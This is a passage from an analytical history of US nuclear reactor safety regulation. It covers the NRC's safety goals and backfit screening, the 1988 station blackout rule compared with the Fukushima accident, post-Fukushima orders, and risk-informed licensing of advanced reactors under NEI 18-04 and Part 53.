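The goals have had more influence on proposals to make existing plants safer. In 1990, the Commission told its staff to treat the goals as a definition of "how safe is safe enough" and as guidance on how far to go when proposing improvements. This guidance matters because the backfit rule requires most improvements that go beyond adequate protection to increase safety substantially, and the Commission had never put a number on "substantially".

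From 1995, the staff's guidelines used the safety goals to help decide which proposed requirements to pursue. An analyst estimates how much a proposal would reduce the core damage frequency at the affected plants. A reduction of at least 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is clearly substantial, and the staff then compares costs and benefits. For smaller reductions, the analyst also considers how likely the containment is to fail early after core damage, or to be bypassed. If that chance is more than 1 in 10, the proposal gets closer attention. Some proposals need a management decision. The staff drops the proposals with the least effect unless a senior official decides the test does not apply.

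The screen makes it hard to require improvements at a plant that already looks safe. If analysts put a plant's core damage frequency at 5 × 10⁻⁵, even a change that eliminated every core melt could not reduce it by 10⁻⁴. Any further requirement has to rely on the containment test, a management decision or a qualitative argument, all of which the guidelines allow. This is a reasonable way to spend limited money if the estimate is right. But if the analysts have missed an important accident, the low estimate will make it harder to require the equipment that might stop it.

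A proposal that passes the screen still has to justify its cost. In another invented example, a new pump lowers the frequency of a large release by 10⁻⁵ a year for the thirty years a plant has left to run. Each release would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem. The pump would avert an expected 10⁻⁵ × 30 × 5,000,000 = 1,500 person-rem, worth $1.5 million at the trial value of $1,000 per person-rem. If the pump cost $5 million and had no other benefits, the NRC would normally reject it, even though the accident it makes less likely might cost many billions of dollars.

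### Small increases in risk

Companies also wanted to use the goals, often to show that they could safely relax a requirement, for example by testing a valve less often or keeping a diesel generator out of service longer for repairs. In 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how a company can use PRA to support a change in the terms of its license.

The ACRS had agreed that the NRC should allow some increases in risk, and recommended dividing requests into acceptable, unacceptable and doubtful ones. The guide's numbers, per reactor-year, are:

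| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁶ | Less than 10⁻⁷ | Considers the request without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that it is high |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers the request if total core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ and total large early release frequency is below 10⁻⁵ |
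| More than 10⁻⁵ | More than 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally approve it |

Besides showing that the change would add little risk, the company must comply with the regulations or request an exemption, preserve defense in depth and safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change.

An analyst can sometimes estimate an increase of 10⁻⁶ even when the total could be wrong by a factor of ten, because a difference can be easier to estimate than a total. If the analyst has overlooked an earthquake that would destroy the plant whether or not the valve worked, the omission affects the total but not the estimated effect of testing the valve less often. That estimate will be wrong, though, if the valve would have helped in the overlooked accident, so the guide does not let a company give up defense in depth just because the calculated increase is small.

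Several small changes can add up. Ten increases of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would each fall in the most lenient row, but they total 9 × 10⁻⁶, close to the most the guide normally allows for a single request. The guide therefore tells reviewers to consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes. The ACRS also favored letting companies combine related changes, so that an improvement in one place could offset a relaxation elsewhere. It thought the overall effect on the plant mattered most.

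Annual averages can hide short periods of high risk, such as when a plant has shut down and drained part of its cooling system for maintenance. The ACRS gave the example of a core damage frequency of 10⁻² per reactor-year that lasts for one day. That day contributes 10⁻²/365, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than a quarter of the annual guideline. The safety goals have no separate limit for such periods.

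At a 1999 workshop on revising the goals, a representative of the advocacy group Public Citizen said that the NRC would use new goals to relax its rules, and doubted that existing PRAs were valid. The first concern was well founded, since relaxing some rules was one of the purposes of Regulatory Guide 1.174. Relaxing them would not necessarily make plants less safe, because a company that stops doing useless tests may have more time for useful ones.

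### What the numbers leave out

The Commission chose to compare the mean of each risk estimate with the health objectives. A mean takes into account a small chance that the risk is much higher, which may not affect the median. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 95 percent chance that a plant's core damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ and a 5 percent chance that it is 10⁻³. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

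This plant would still meet the 10⁻⁴ guideline, despite a 1 in 20 chance of being ten times over it. The Commission knew that a mean was not enough and told the staff to examine the uncertainties and support the result with deterministic arguments. The ACRS had complained in 1986 that it saw no proper guidance on how to do this. A decade later it advised against relying on the mean when the range was very wide, and recommended finding out why. It also pointed out that a mean covers only the uncertainties in the model, and analysts usually left out the physical layout of equipment and how a company ran its plant.

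In 1987 the committee proposed a separate objective for how well a company operates its plant. It called this essential to a meaningful safety goal, but could not say how to measure it. In 1990 the commissioners all agreed that good operation was vital, but they declined to change the policy and told the staff to treat operation as a major source of uncertainty.

The Commission left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but promised to do whatever was necessary to keep that risk very low. The staff kept the exclusion in the proposed revision of January 2001. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, repeated that nobody could provide a measure of the risk and, in the next sentence, described it as "very low", although the agency had no calculation to support that description. Leaving out a number that nobody can estimate is honest, and the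 NRC regulates security separately. But the exclusion means that a plant can meet the safety goals without anyone knowing its total risk.

Land contamination was a more deliberate omission. The health objectives count deaths, so a successful evacuation improves a plant's result even if nobody can go home afterward. A large release after everyone has left does not count toward the early-release guideline either. Chernobyl had shown how much land an accident could ruin. In 1985, before that accident, a staff group had concluded that $1,000 per person-rem was enough to cover the health effects and property damage outside a plant. The group excluded any further value people might attach to farmland, parks or burial grounds because it was too hard to quantify.

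In 2000 the staff considered a goal for land contamination but decided against it, saying its models were too weak to predict contamination far from a plant. It suggested instead a general statement that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. The Commission would accept only a promise to consider the need to minimize such impacts, and then shelved the whole revision. Weak models are a poor reason to leave out a goal, since the Commission had adopted health objectives despite large uncertainties in the calculations behind them.

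The question of economic consequences came up again after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The staff gave the Commission the options of keeping its existing approach, improving its cost-benefit guidance, or exploring larger changes, including a policy on property damage modeled on the safety goals. Most of the ACRS favored exploring larger changes, but three members preferred better guidance because it would fix known inconsistencies and keep regulation stable. In March 2013 the Commission chose better guidance and wrote that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection of public health and safety.

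## The 1988 rule on loss of power and the Fukushima accident

In June 1988, two years after it adopted the safety goals, the NRC issued a rule on station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating current, both from the grid and from its own emergency generators. No station blackout had damaged a core by then. In 2011 a blackout melted three cores at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which allows a comparison between the accident regulators had prepared for and the one that happened.

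### How a plant loses its power

A nuclear plant normally runs its safety pumps on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators start automatically. If they fail too, the plant still has batteries, which supply direct current for instruments and controls, and usually a pump driven by steam from the reactor's decay heat. Together these can keep the core cool for some hours, until the batteries or the water tanks run out. In a pressurized-water reactor, the seals on the main coolant pumps may also leak, because nothing is cooling them. If operators cannot restore power in time, the core melts, and most of the equipment for cooling the containment has no power either.

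The Reactor Safety Study found in 1975 that blackout could be an important part of the risk at one of its two plants. Operating experience later showed that the power supplies were less reliable than designers had expected. The NRC reported in the Federal Register (1988) that a given plant lost all outside power about once in 10 years, and that a diesel generator failed about once in 40 tries.

For a plant that had two generators and needed one, the NRC put the chance of both failing at about 1 in 500. The chance would be 1 in 1,600 if the generators failed independently, but the NRC also counted shared faults and maintenance. Multiplying the NRC's figure by the frequency of grid failures gives one blackout in about 5,000 years of operation. A few plants had already lost power from both the grid and their generators, but they restored it before any harm was done.

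The existing regulations required reliable power supplies but did not require a plant to survive without them. A licensing appeal board thought this was a mistake for St. Lucie 2 in Florida, where it estimated the chance of a blackout at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. The board made blackout a design-basis event there and warned that the same reasoning might apply to most power reactors. The Commission upheld the decision for St. Lucie but did not extend it to other plants.

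### Setting a coping time

The 1988 rule is Section 50.63 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, eCFR's *Loss of all alternating current power*, requires each light-water plant to be able to withstand a blackout "for a specified duration" and recover from it. This duration, or coping time, depends on how many spare generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses outside power, and how long restoring that power would probably take.

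Rubin, in *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout*, the NRC staff's 1988 cost-benefit study, shows how to turn these into hours. For a plant with two generators that needs only one, the coping times are:

| Generator failure rate | Most reliable outside power | Intermediate | Least reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 in 40 tries | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
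| Up to 1 in 20 tries | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

A company whose generators failed more than once in 20 tries had to improve them. Rubin estimated that 30 of a hundred reactors had the most reliable kind of outside power, 60 the intermediate kind and 10 the least reliable.

Weather largely determined how a site was classed, because storms caused most of the long outages. The staff estimated the yearly frequency of outages from severe weather as

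f = 0.00013s + bt + 0.012w + ch,

where s is the annual snowfall in inches, t is the number of strong tornadoes per square mile per year, w is the number of storms per year with winds of 75 to 124 miles per hour, and h is the number of hurricanes per year. The factor b is 12.5 if the power lines leave the plant in several directions and 72.3 if they share one route. The factor c is 0.78 if salt spray could short out the plant's switchyard, and zero otherwise.

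A hypothetical site has 30 inches of snow, 0.00004 tornadoes per square mile, a windstorm every twenty years, several power line routes and no salt spray. For this site, the formula gives 0.0039 + 0.0005 + 0.0006 = 0.005 outages a year, or one every 200 years. The formula has no term for earthquakes or floods.

### Risk, cost and legal basis

Rubin assumed that every plant could already cope with a blackout for two hours, and estimated that blackouts would damage a core 4.2 times per 100,000 reactor-years on average. The rule would lower this to 1.6. The benefit varied widely between plants. At a typical plant with one spare generator, extending the coping time from two hours to four would roughly halve the frequency of core damage. At a plant that needed two of its three generators, and whose generators were less reliable, extending it from two hours to eight would cut the frequency by a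 factor of fifteen.

The rule would prevent 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per reactor per year, or 0.065 accidents across 100 reactors with 25 years left to run. At about 2 million person-rem per accident, that would avert 130,000 person-rem. Rubin added up the plants individually and got about 145,000. The rule cost $60 million, mostly for analysis, procedures and bigger batteries. That is about $400 per person-rem averted, well below the NRC's guideline of $1,000.

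Rubin also calculated the chance that a blackout would damage at least one core among 125 reactors in 25 years. It was 1 in 8 without the rule and 1 in 20 with it. The staff considered 1 in 20 "reasonable assurance" that the accident would not happen. That is a generous reading of the phrase, since blackout was only one of several ways to damage a core.

The Commission declared that "no undue risk exists with, or without," the rule. It therefore justified the rule as an improvement beyond adequate protection, and such improvements had to pass the cost test for backfits. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that plants needed the changes to comply with an existing requirement for reliable power, and that cost was therefore irrelevant. The Commission replied that the existing requirement had never included surviving a blackout. Most of the industry's letters opposed any general rule, and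 an industry group offered voluntary measures instead.

Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, an advocacy group, wanted the analysis to include earthquakes. The NRC answered that earthquakes contributed little to core damage from blackouts, and for the same reason it did not require companies to build new blackout equipment to withstand them. Illinois asked the NRC to give credit only for equipment built and maintained to the highest safety standards, but the NRC expected that to cost much more and reduce the risk very little.

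The calculation also depended on how well the generators were protected from shared faults. Rubin assumed that companies had minimized these faults as far as practical by following existing standards. If they had not, core damage could be significantly more frequent. Generators had failed in 2.2 percent of real emergencies but only 1.4 percent of tests, a sign that the estimates might be optimistic.

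### The rule in practice

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) found that the rule had reduced the estimated frequency of core damage by 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, slightly more than the staff had expected. Every plant could cope with a station blackout for either four or eight hours. Only 3 of 102 plants had generators that failed more than once in 20 tries on average, compared with 11 of 78 in an earlier survey.

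The staff had underestimated the cost by a factor of four, mainly because some companies bought additional power supplies. These had other benefits, such as permission to take a diesel generator out of service for longer. The reviewers warned that this extra time out of service was eroding some of the safety gain. They also found that some of the new supplies depended on the plant's other sources of power, which they were meant to replace. Still, they concluded that "no additional generic actions are warranted".

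The NRC did not require companies to update their approved coping times, even if the grid became less reliable. More importantly, the review measured success by the same kind of risk estimate that had justified the rule. It could show that companies had reduced the risks in the model, but it was not designed to find causes of blackout that the model had left out.

### March 11, 2011

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan while units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running and units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down. The NRC's *Station Blackout* (2012), a request for comments on a new rule, describes what followed:

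1. The three running reactors shut down automatically. The plant lost its outside power, and the diesel generators started at all six units. Up to this point, the plant had responded normally.
2. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami more than 14 meters high flooded the site. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. One air-cooled generator kept working at unit 6.
3. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries early on, so operators had few working instruments and could not control valves from the control room.
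4. Operators lost the ability to cool unit 1 after several hours, unit 3 after about 36 hours and unit 2 after about 70. All three cores melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around units 1, 3 and 4.

Outside power did not return to the damaged units for more than a week. The accident contradicted most of what the 1988 rule took for granted:

| Assumption behind the rule | At Fukushima |
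|---|---|
| Equipment faults or weather cut off the grid, and the generators usually still work | The earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami it caused disabled the generators |
| The batteries work until they run down | Two units lost them early |
| A blackout affects one reactor at a site | Five reactors lost power, and three melted |
| Power returns within hours | Power was out for more than a week |

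A longer coping time, like those in the rule, would not have been enough to prevent the meltdowns. The best-prepared US plants had to show that they could cope for eight hours. Unit 3 kept its cooling for more than four times that long and unit 2 for nearly nine times that long, but both still melted. The operators also had to deal with several failing reactors at once, so an explosion or a radiation leak at one unit interrupted work at its neighbors. The ACRS had raised this danger in 1979, after Three Mile Island.

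### How good the prediction was

Risk analysts had arguably focused on the right kind of accident. By 2011, they had found that blackouts accounted for more than 70 percent of the total risk at some US plants. In a 1988 report, Rubin warned that a core melt caused by a blackout might burst the containment by overpressure, and that small containments with a low design pressure were the most likely to fail early. The Fukushima reactors that melted had General Electric's small Mark I containment.

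Even the estimated frequency of core-damaging blackouts could have been right. The world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years by 2011. If Rubin's estimate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year had applied to all of them, the chance of at least one such blackout in that time would have been 44 percent. With the lower estimate for plants that met the rule, the chance would have been 20 percent. One accident is too few to rule out either estimate.

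But this agreement is largely luck, because the estimates excluded the kind of event that caused the accident. When the staff developed the rule, it judged that fires, floods and earthquakes were unlikely to cut off outside power, and that other regulations already protected plants against them. Those regulations require a plant to withstand the worst natural events on record in its area, with a margin because records are short, but the margin does not help much if a flood exceeds it. The NRC's 2012 notice describes a "cliff-edge" effect, in which a small rise in the water makes the consequences much worse. Once the water passes a certain level, the plant goes from having all its generators working to having none.

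An event that disables both the grid and the generators removes the benefit of having spare generators. Rubin's analysis used 46 complete losses of outside power in the United States through 1983, the longest lasting almost nine hours. Since none of the 46 lasted longer than that, up to 6 percent of outages could do so, at 95 percent confidence. At one outage every ten years, there could be a longer one as often as every 160 years. If the generators failed independently of the grid, once in 500 tries, a long loss of both grid and generator power would happen at most once in 80,000 years. If whatever caused the long outage always disabled the generators too, the limit would be once in 160 years.

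Analysts could have included floods in the calculation, since a flood can be put in an event tree as easily as a broken pipe. The NRC had asked companies to look at floods and earthquakes in the plant examinations of 1991. But it is hard to know how often a flood of a given height occurs. A hundred years of records without one shows only that it happens fewer than about 3 times a century, while even a flood that occurs once in 10,000 years, if it disables every generator, would cause more blackout accidents than Rubin predicted from all other causes.

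A longer geological record can help if people act on it. Fukushima's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had protected the plant against a tsunami of about 6 meters, although 2008 calculations for the company had shown that one of more than 15 meters was possible. The failure was in the company's response rather than its risk assessment, and it shows why a plant also needs equipment that will work whatever has cut off the power.

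### The task force's proposals

Twelve days after the earthquake, NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko ordered a review by a group of senior staff, the Near-Term Task Force. The task force reported on July 12, 2011, that it had found no imminent danger at US plants. It made twelve recommendations, according to the NRC's history of severe-accident regulation.

The most ambitious recommendation was that the NRC should establish a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework for adequate protection". The agency had dealt with accidents beyond the design basis one at a time, through separate rules such as those on blackout, failed shutdown and hydrogen. Some were mandatory and others voluntary, and the task force called the result a patchwork. It wanted an "extended design-basis" category for such requirements and a policy that treated them as essential to adequate protection. It also wanted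 the NRC to give defense in depth more weight in its cost-benefit guidelines, which then emphasized calculated risk.

The task force's proposal would have made the kind of protection required by the blackout rule part of the minimum safety requirements. The Commission had adopted the rule in 1988 as a worthwhile addition to that minimum. The proposal could also have made it easier to require equipment for accidents rated very unlikely in risk assessments.

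For blackout itself, the task force proposed three stages of protection:

- Every plant should be able to cope for at least 8 hours without alternating current.
- It should have the equipment, procedures and training to keep the core and the spent fuel cool for 72 hours.
- It should arrange in advance for outside help that could arrive even if a disaster had damaged the roads.

The task force also wanted companies to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards, upgrade their plants where necessary, and check the hazards again every ten years.

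The Commission told its staff in August 2011 to consider the new framework separately from the other recommendations. In December it supported work on the most urgent measures but said that acting on the premise of redefining adequate protection was "premature" without a fully developed justification. It also asked for requirements that would let each plant choose its own methods.

### Orders and their legal grounds

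Three months later, the Commission did use adequate protection as the basis for some of the changes. On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders, and it replaced one of them in 2013:

| Order | Requirement | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation strategies, 2012 | Keep the reactor core, containment and spent fuel safe after an extreme external event | Adequate protection, so no cost test |
| Hardened vents, 2012 | Reliable vents for Mark I and Mark II containments | Adequate protection, so no cost test |
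| Fuel-pool instruments, 2012 | Reliable water-level gauges | A special exemption from the backfit rule |
| Severe-accident vents, 2013 | Vents that also work after the core is damaged | A substantial safety improvement worth its cost |

The order on mitigation strategies sets no fixed coping time. A plant first uses its installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally equipment brought from off site that can keep it safe indefinitely. The industry's program, FLEX, keeps additional equipment at two national response centers. All operating reactors complied by June 2018.

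This approach deals with Fukushima's main problem better than a longer battery life would, because the portable equipment can be used after many kinds of disaster, including ones nobody has predicted. But the equipment must survive whatever disabled the permanent equipment, and workers must be able to reach, connect and run it, possibly at several reactors at once.

The NRC issued the order on instruments because of confusion during the accident. Unit 4's fuel was in a spent fuel pool, a deep tank that keeps used fuel under water. Officials feared that the pool had run dry, but they had no reliable way to check. The new gauges show whether the water is at its normal level, still high enough to shield workers, or close to the top of the fuel. The ACRS had asked the NRC to reconsider the urgency of this work and to base the schedule on an estimate of how much risk the pools added. The Commission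 exempted the order from the backfit rule, so it did not have to find that the gauges were either necessary for adequate protection or worth their cost under the usual test.

The change in the status of blackout protection is harder to explain. In 1988 the Commission found no undue risk even without a blackout rule. In 2012 it considered much more demanding preparations necessary for adequate protection, although no US plant had suffered an accident caused by a blackout in between. The Commission can raise the standard when it learns something new, and Fukushima was new information. But the decision shows that the standard depended little on calculated accident frequencies, since one foreign accident led to a change that decades of risk estimates had not.

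### The framework and the filters

In 2014 the Commission rejected the staff's main suggestions for carrying out the proposed framework, including a formal category for events beyond the design basis, and closed the task force's recommendation. It left the broader ideas to a separate project on risk management, and in 2016 it decided to keep the existing framework. The NRC could still impose new requirements case by case, as it had in 2012, but it had not committed to any general test for deciding which were essential.

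The vents raised a similar question about defense in depth. After a core melt, venting gas to save the containment also releases radioactive material, much of which a filter would trap. In November 2012, the NRC staff recommended requiring filters on Mark I and Mark II containments. The calculated benefits of the filters did not cover their cost, so the staff relied on considerations that were hard to quantify, especially the value of another barrier when these small containments were under threat. The ACRS favored letting companies choose how to reduce the release.

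In March 2013, the Commission required vents that would work during a severe accident but did not require filters. It asked the staff to consider filtering and other ways to limit releases in a separate rulemaking. Two years later, the staff estimated that the cancer risk from these accidents was well below the safety goal, and the Commission ended the rulemaking. The staff had argued that a filter would help even if the risk estimate was wrong. Using the estimate to decide the matter did not really answer that argument, but without some limit of this kind, defense in depth could justify almost any new barrier.

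Companies did have to reduce the need for the most harmful releases. They could either install a second vent high in the containment or show that they were unlikely to need one. The vent that was already required releases gas through a pool of water, which removes some of the radioactive material. All 17 affected sites complied by June 2019.

### The 2019 rule

The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond Design Basis Events* (2019) turned the orders on mitigation strategies and fuel-pool instruments into a general rule that also covers applicants for new plants. By then, companies had recalculated their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. Several had added flood walls, watertight doors, pumps or stronger supports, or changed their emergency plans.

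The main dispute was over whether the portable equipment had to be usable in these newly calculated floods and earthquakes. In 2015, the Commission affirmed that companies needed to address the new flood estimates in their mitigation strategies. The staff's draft final rule of December 2016 would have made this a general requirement for both floods and earthquakes. In January 2019, the Commission voted three to two to remove the requirement. The majority decided that the requirement was not necessary for adequate protection at every plant, and that the staff should consider the new hazards plant by plant under the backfit rule.

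The final rule requires companies to protect the portable equipment against natural events as severe as those in the plant's original design basis. Commissioners Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for hazards that engineers had often calculated decades earlier, when they knew much less about floods and earthquakes.

The majority reasonably argued that hazards differ from site to site and that many companies had already dealt with theirs, but the dissenters had the better argument about the equipment's purpose. Suppose a plant was designed for a 5-meter flood and a new study finds that 7 meters is possible. Portable pumps protected only to 5 meters could be lost in the same flood as the permanent ones. The company might store them on higher ground anyway, but under the 2019 rule, the NRC would have to justify requiring that at each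 such plant.

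## Approving reactor designs that have no operating record

Every reactor in the dispute over flood protection was cooled by ordinary water, and the United States had by then run such plants for thousands of reactor-years. Developers now want licenses for reactors cooled by helium, liquid sodium or molten salt. Test reactors or older relatives of some of these designs have operated, but most of the designs have never run as commercial plants, so they have no commercial record of normal operation or accidents. Their regulators have roughly as little operating experience to draw on as the AEC had in 1956, although they also have fifty years of practice with PRA.

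### Why the old measures fit badly

Core damage frequency suits water-cooled solid fuel, which melts if the water is lost. It means little for a molten salt reactor. The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, a small test reactor at Oak Ridge in the 1960s, ran on uranium dissolved in salt at about 650°C, so its fuel was liquid during normal operation. Helium-cooled reactors have solid fuel, but designers expect it to release a little radioactive material slowly in a severe accident, so there is no obvious point at which to call the core damaged.

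The standard lists of accidents have the same problem. *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*, a report from a project led by Southern Company and partly funded by the Energy Department, describes PRISM, a design with two sodium-cooled reactors. One of its eight coolant pumps should fail about once a year. If the normal cooling and a backup fan then fail too, air rising naturally around the outside of the containment vessel can carry away the decay heat without electricity. But the pumps also heat the sodium they move, and if too many keep running, the air cannot remove the heat fast enough and the fuel overheats. An analyst using a list for water-cooled plants would look for pumps that stop and could easily miss this source of heat.

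The NRC could handle such designs one at a time by granting exemptions. According to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), Congress wanted a more general approach and in 2019 directed the agency to write a framework for many types of reactor.

### Putting a number on "credible"

According to the NRC's history of the safety goals, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a general method in 1967. He proposed judging each accident by its frequency and by how much radioactive iodine it would release, allowing larger releases for rarer accidents.

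The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has since developed this idea into NEI 18-04 (NEI, 2019), a licensing method for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. The NRC endorsed a revised version as one acceptable approach in June 2020, according to the agency's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Guidance for Non-LWR Licensing Basis Development*.

The designer starts with a PRA and groups similar accident sequences together. The average estimated frequency of each group decides its category:

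- Anticipated events happen at least once in 100 plant-years.
- Design-basis events happen between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years.
- Beyond-design-basis events happen between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million plant-years.

Analysts state frequencies per plant-year because one plant may contain several small reactors. If the uncertainty range for an event's frequency crosses the boundary between two categories, the designer has to evaluate the event in both. Analysts also keep sequences rarer than the cutoff in the probabilistic risk assessment, to check that the consequences do not suddenly get much worse just below it.

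When the Atomic Energy Commission decided in 1962 which accidents were credible, it didn't state a probability. The Nuclear Energy Institute's probability cutoff is explicit, so critics can challenge it. They can also challenge the estimate that puts a particular accident below the cutoff, which is likely to be more useful.

The next step is to estimate the dose that each event would give someone at the site boundary in the 30 days after the release starts. The designer compares this dose with the frequency-consequence target, a line on a chart that joins these points:

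| Frequency per plant-year | Target dose | Basis for the dose | Frequency × dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 rem | Annual limit for a member of the public | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 rem | The same annual average | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 rem | Federal guideline for emergency action off site | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem | The NRC's limit for design-basis accidents | 0.0025 |
| 1 in 2 million | 750 rem | The health objective for early death | 0.0004 |

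The 25 rem figure goes back to the 1962 siting rule. The last point, 750 rem once in 2 million years, matches the health objective for early death, which is an annual risk of about 1 in 2 million. A dose of 750 rem would kill almost anyone without intensive treatment, so a person's annual risk of death from it is about the same as their annual chance of receiving it.

Both scales on the chart are logarithmic, and the lines between the points are straight. For design-basis events, the target dose is therefore approximately

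d = (0.01/f)^0.7 rem,

where f is the frequency per plant-year. The falling numbers in the last column of the table mean that the target becomes stricter as accidents get worse. An accident that is 100 times rarer may give only 25 times the dose.

The line applies to each event separately, so a plant with many events just below it could still be dangerous. NEI therefore adds three limits on the total. Events that give someone at the boundary more than 0.1 rem should together occur no more than once a year, and the combined risks of all events must meet the two health objectives.

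NEI intends the line to direct attention to the events that matter most, not to separate acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. The designer then weighs other evidence, including defense in depth. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain estimate, and it means that a plant with an event above the line does not automatically fail. The NRC similarly declined to turn its safety goals into an upper limit.

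### A helium leak on the chart

The Southern Company project's report applies an early form of the method to a 1980s design for a plant with four helium-cooled reactors. One of its sequences goes like this:

1. A very small leak opens in the system that holds the helium. The analysts expected about 0.22 such leaks per plant-year, or one every four and a half years.
2. The control rods shut the reactor down.
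3. The main cooling system and a separate shutdown cooling system both fail. The frequencies in the report imply that this follows about one leak in 700.
4. A passive system around the reactor vessel removes the decay heat. Some radioactive material escapes into the building with the helium, and a little more comes out of the hot fuel later.

The whole sequence has an estimated frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, or once in about 3,300 years, so it is a design-basis event. The formula gives a target dose of (0.01/0.0003)^0.7, or about 12 rem. Events that NEI calls risk-significant get special attention. An event is risk-significant if its dose is more than 0.0025 rem and its frequency is at least 1 percent of what the line allows for that dose. This leak would meet both conditions at about 1 rem, well below the 12 rem target.

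The plant's designers used a slightly different line, and all the events for the plant fell far below it. A large margin is useful because the estimated frequencies could be wrong. If the two cooling systems failed together ten times as often as the analysts thought, the target dose would drop from 12 rem to a little over 2.

NEI also keeps a deterministic check. For each design-basis event, the designer assumes that only safety-related equipment works and shows, using cautious assumptions, that the dose stays below 25 rem. In the helium plant, a moderate leak with normal cooling still working happens about once in 100 plant-years. In the corresponding design-basis accident, both ordinary cooling systems have also failed, which has an estimated frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per plant-year. The designer has to analyze this accident even though it is more than 150,000 times rarer than the leak and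 its frequency is well below the cutoff for beyond-design-basis events.

The check therefore gives some protection against errors in the PRA, at least for accidents that resemble the ones the analysts found. But NEI drops the usual single-failure criterion, which it considers unnecessary for these reactors because they combine several different kinds of protection.

### Frequencies without failures

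The method depends on frequencies, and a new design has little or no operating record to supply them. For the PRISM reactor, analysts put the chance that the passive air cooling fails badly enough to damage fuel at about 1 in a million demands. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating this at 95 percent confidence would take three million trials without a failure. The analysts instead based their estimate on the system's structure, reasoning that many things would have to be wrong with it at once. The physics is reassuring because warm air rises without pumps, but the estimate still depends on the analysts having thought of everything that could block the flow.

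The analysts looked for single causes of multiple failures. One of their design-basis events is a major hurricane that cuts off outside power and impairs the passive cooling. The 1988 station blackout rule made no comparable allowance for a flood that disabled both the grid and the generators.

They also had to estimate how often PRISM would fail to shut down. They gave the main digital shutdown system a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on demand, mostly from a software fault common to all its channels. A second system runs on a separate digital platform. Assuming one pump failure a year, the sequence falls below the frequency cutoff only if the backup fails in no more than 1 in 200 of the cases where the main system has failed. That looks easy to achieve if the two systems are independent, but it may not be if the engineers who specified both misunderstood the same thing about the reactor.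 Experience with relays at Kahl and breakers at Salem suggests that people tend to learn of such faults only after they appear.

Old test reactors provide little evidence about how often serious accidents happen. The Oak Ridge molten salt reactor left five years of records from testing and operation. Even if all five years were free of serious accidents, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate would be about 0.6 per year, or one every twenty months. The records are much more useful for checking models of how the salt flows and what it does to metal. When the Southern Company project tried its method on this reactor, it covered only three kinds of initiating event and stopped before selecting design-basis accidents, partly because nobody had exhaustively analyzed the reactor's hazards.

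### Part 53

The NRC approved its general framework, Part 53 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, on March 25, 2026, and it took effect on April 29. The 2019 law had given the agency until the end of 2027, according to *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) in the trade magazine Nuclear News. Companies can use Part 53 for both familiar and new reactor types, or they can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52.

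Under Part 53, the designer first identifies the events the plant must handle, then sets criteria for the equipment that handles them, with one set for design-basis accidents and another for the other events in the license. The designer must then show that the equipment will work, using some combination of analysis, test programs, prototype tests and operating experience, and must consider how parts of the plant affect one another. An applicant with no operating experience can rely more heavily on analysis and testing.

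Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has a larger role in the new rules than in the older ones, which started from prescribed requirements and added risk estimates later. Nuclear Engineering International reports that designers may use risk analyses to determine what safety and security requirements their plants need. The role of the safety goals is less definite, because the commissioners let applicants propose their own measures of overall risk. That suits a molten salt reactor, but it may make plants harder to compare.

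In October 2024, the NRC wrote that the proposed framework would still provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The framework would also credit designs whose accidents would develop slowly and release relatively little radioactive material. It is fair to treat those designs differently if someone has tested whether their accidents would behave that way.

### Executive Order 14300

By the time Part 53 was ready, the NRC was rewriting most of its other rules too. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to license reactors faster. The main changes to reactor rules in 2026 were:

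| Rule | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Part 53 | In effect since April 29 |
| Part 57, for very small reactors and others with similar risks | Proposed May 1 |
| Rewrite of reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed July 1, not final by October 22 |
| Removal of the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle | Proposed July 1 |
| Use of evidence from demonstration reactors | Final on October 22, with staff guidance in effect from November 23 |
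| Narrower reviews by the ACRS | Direct final rule announced November 12 |

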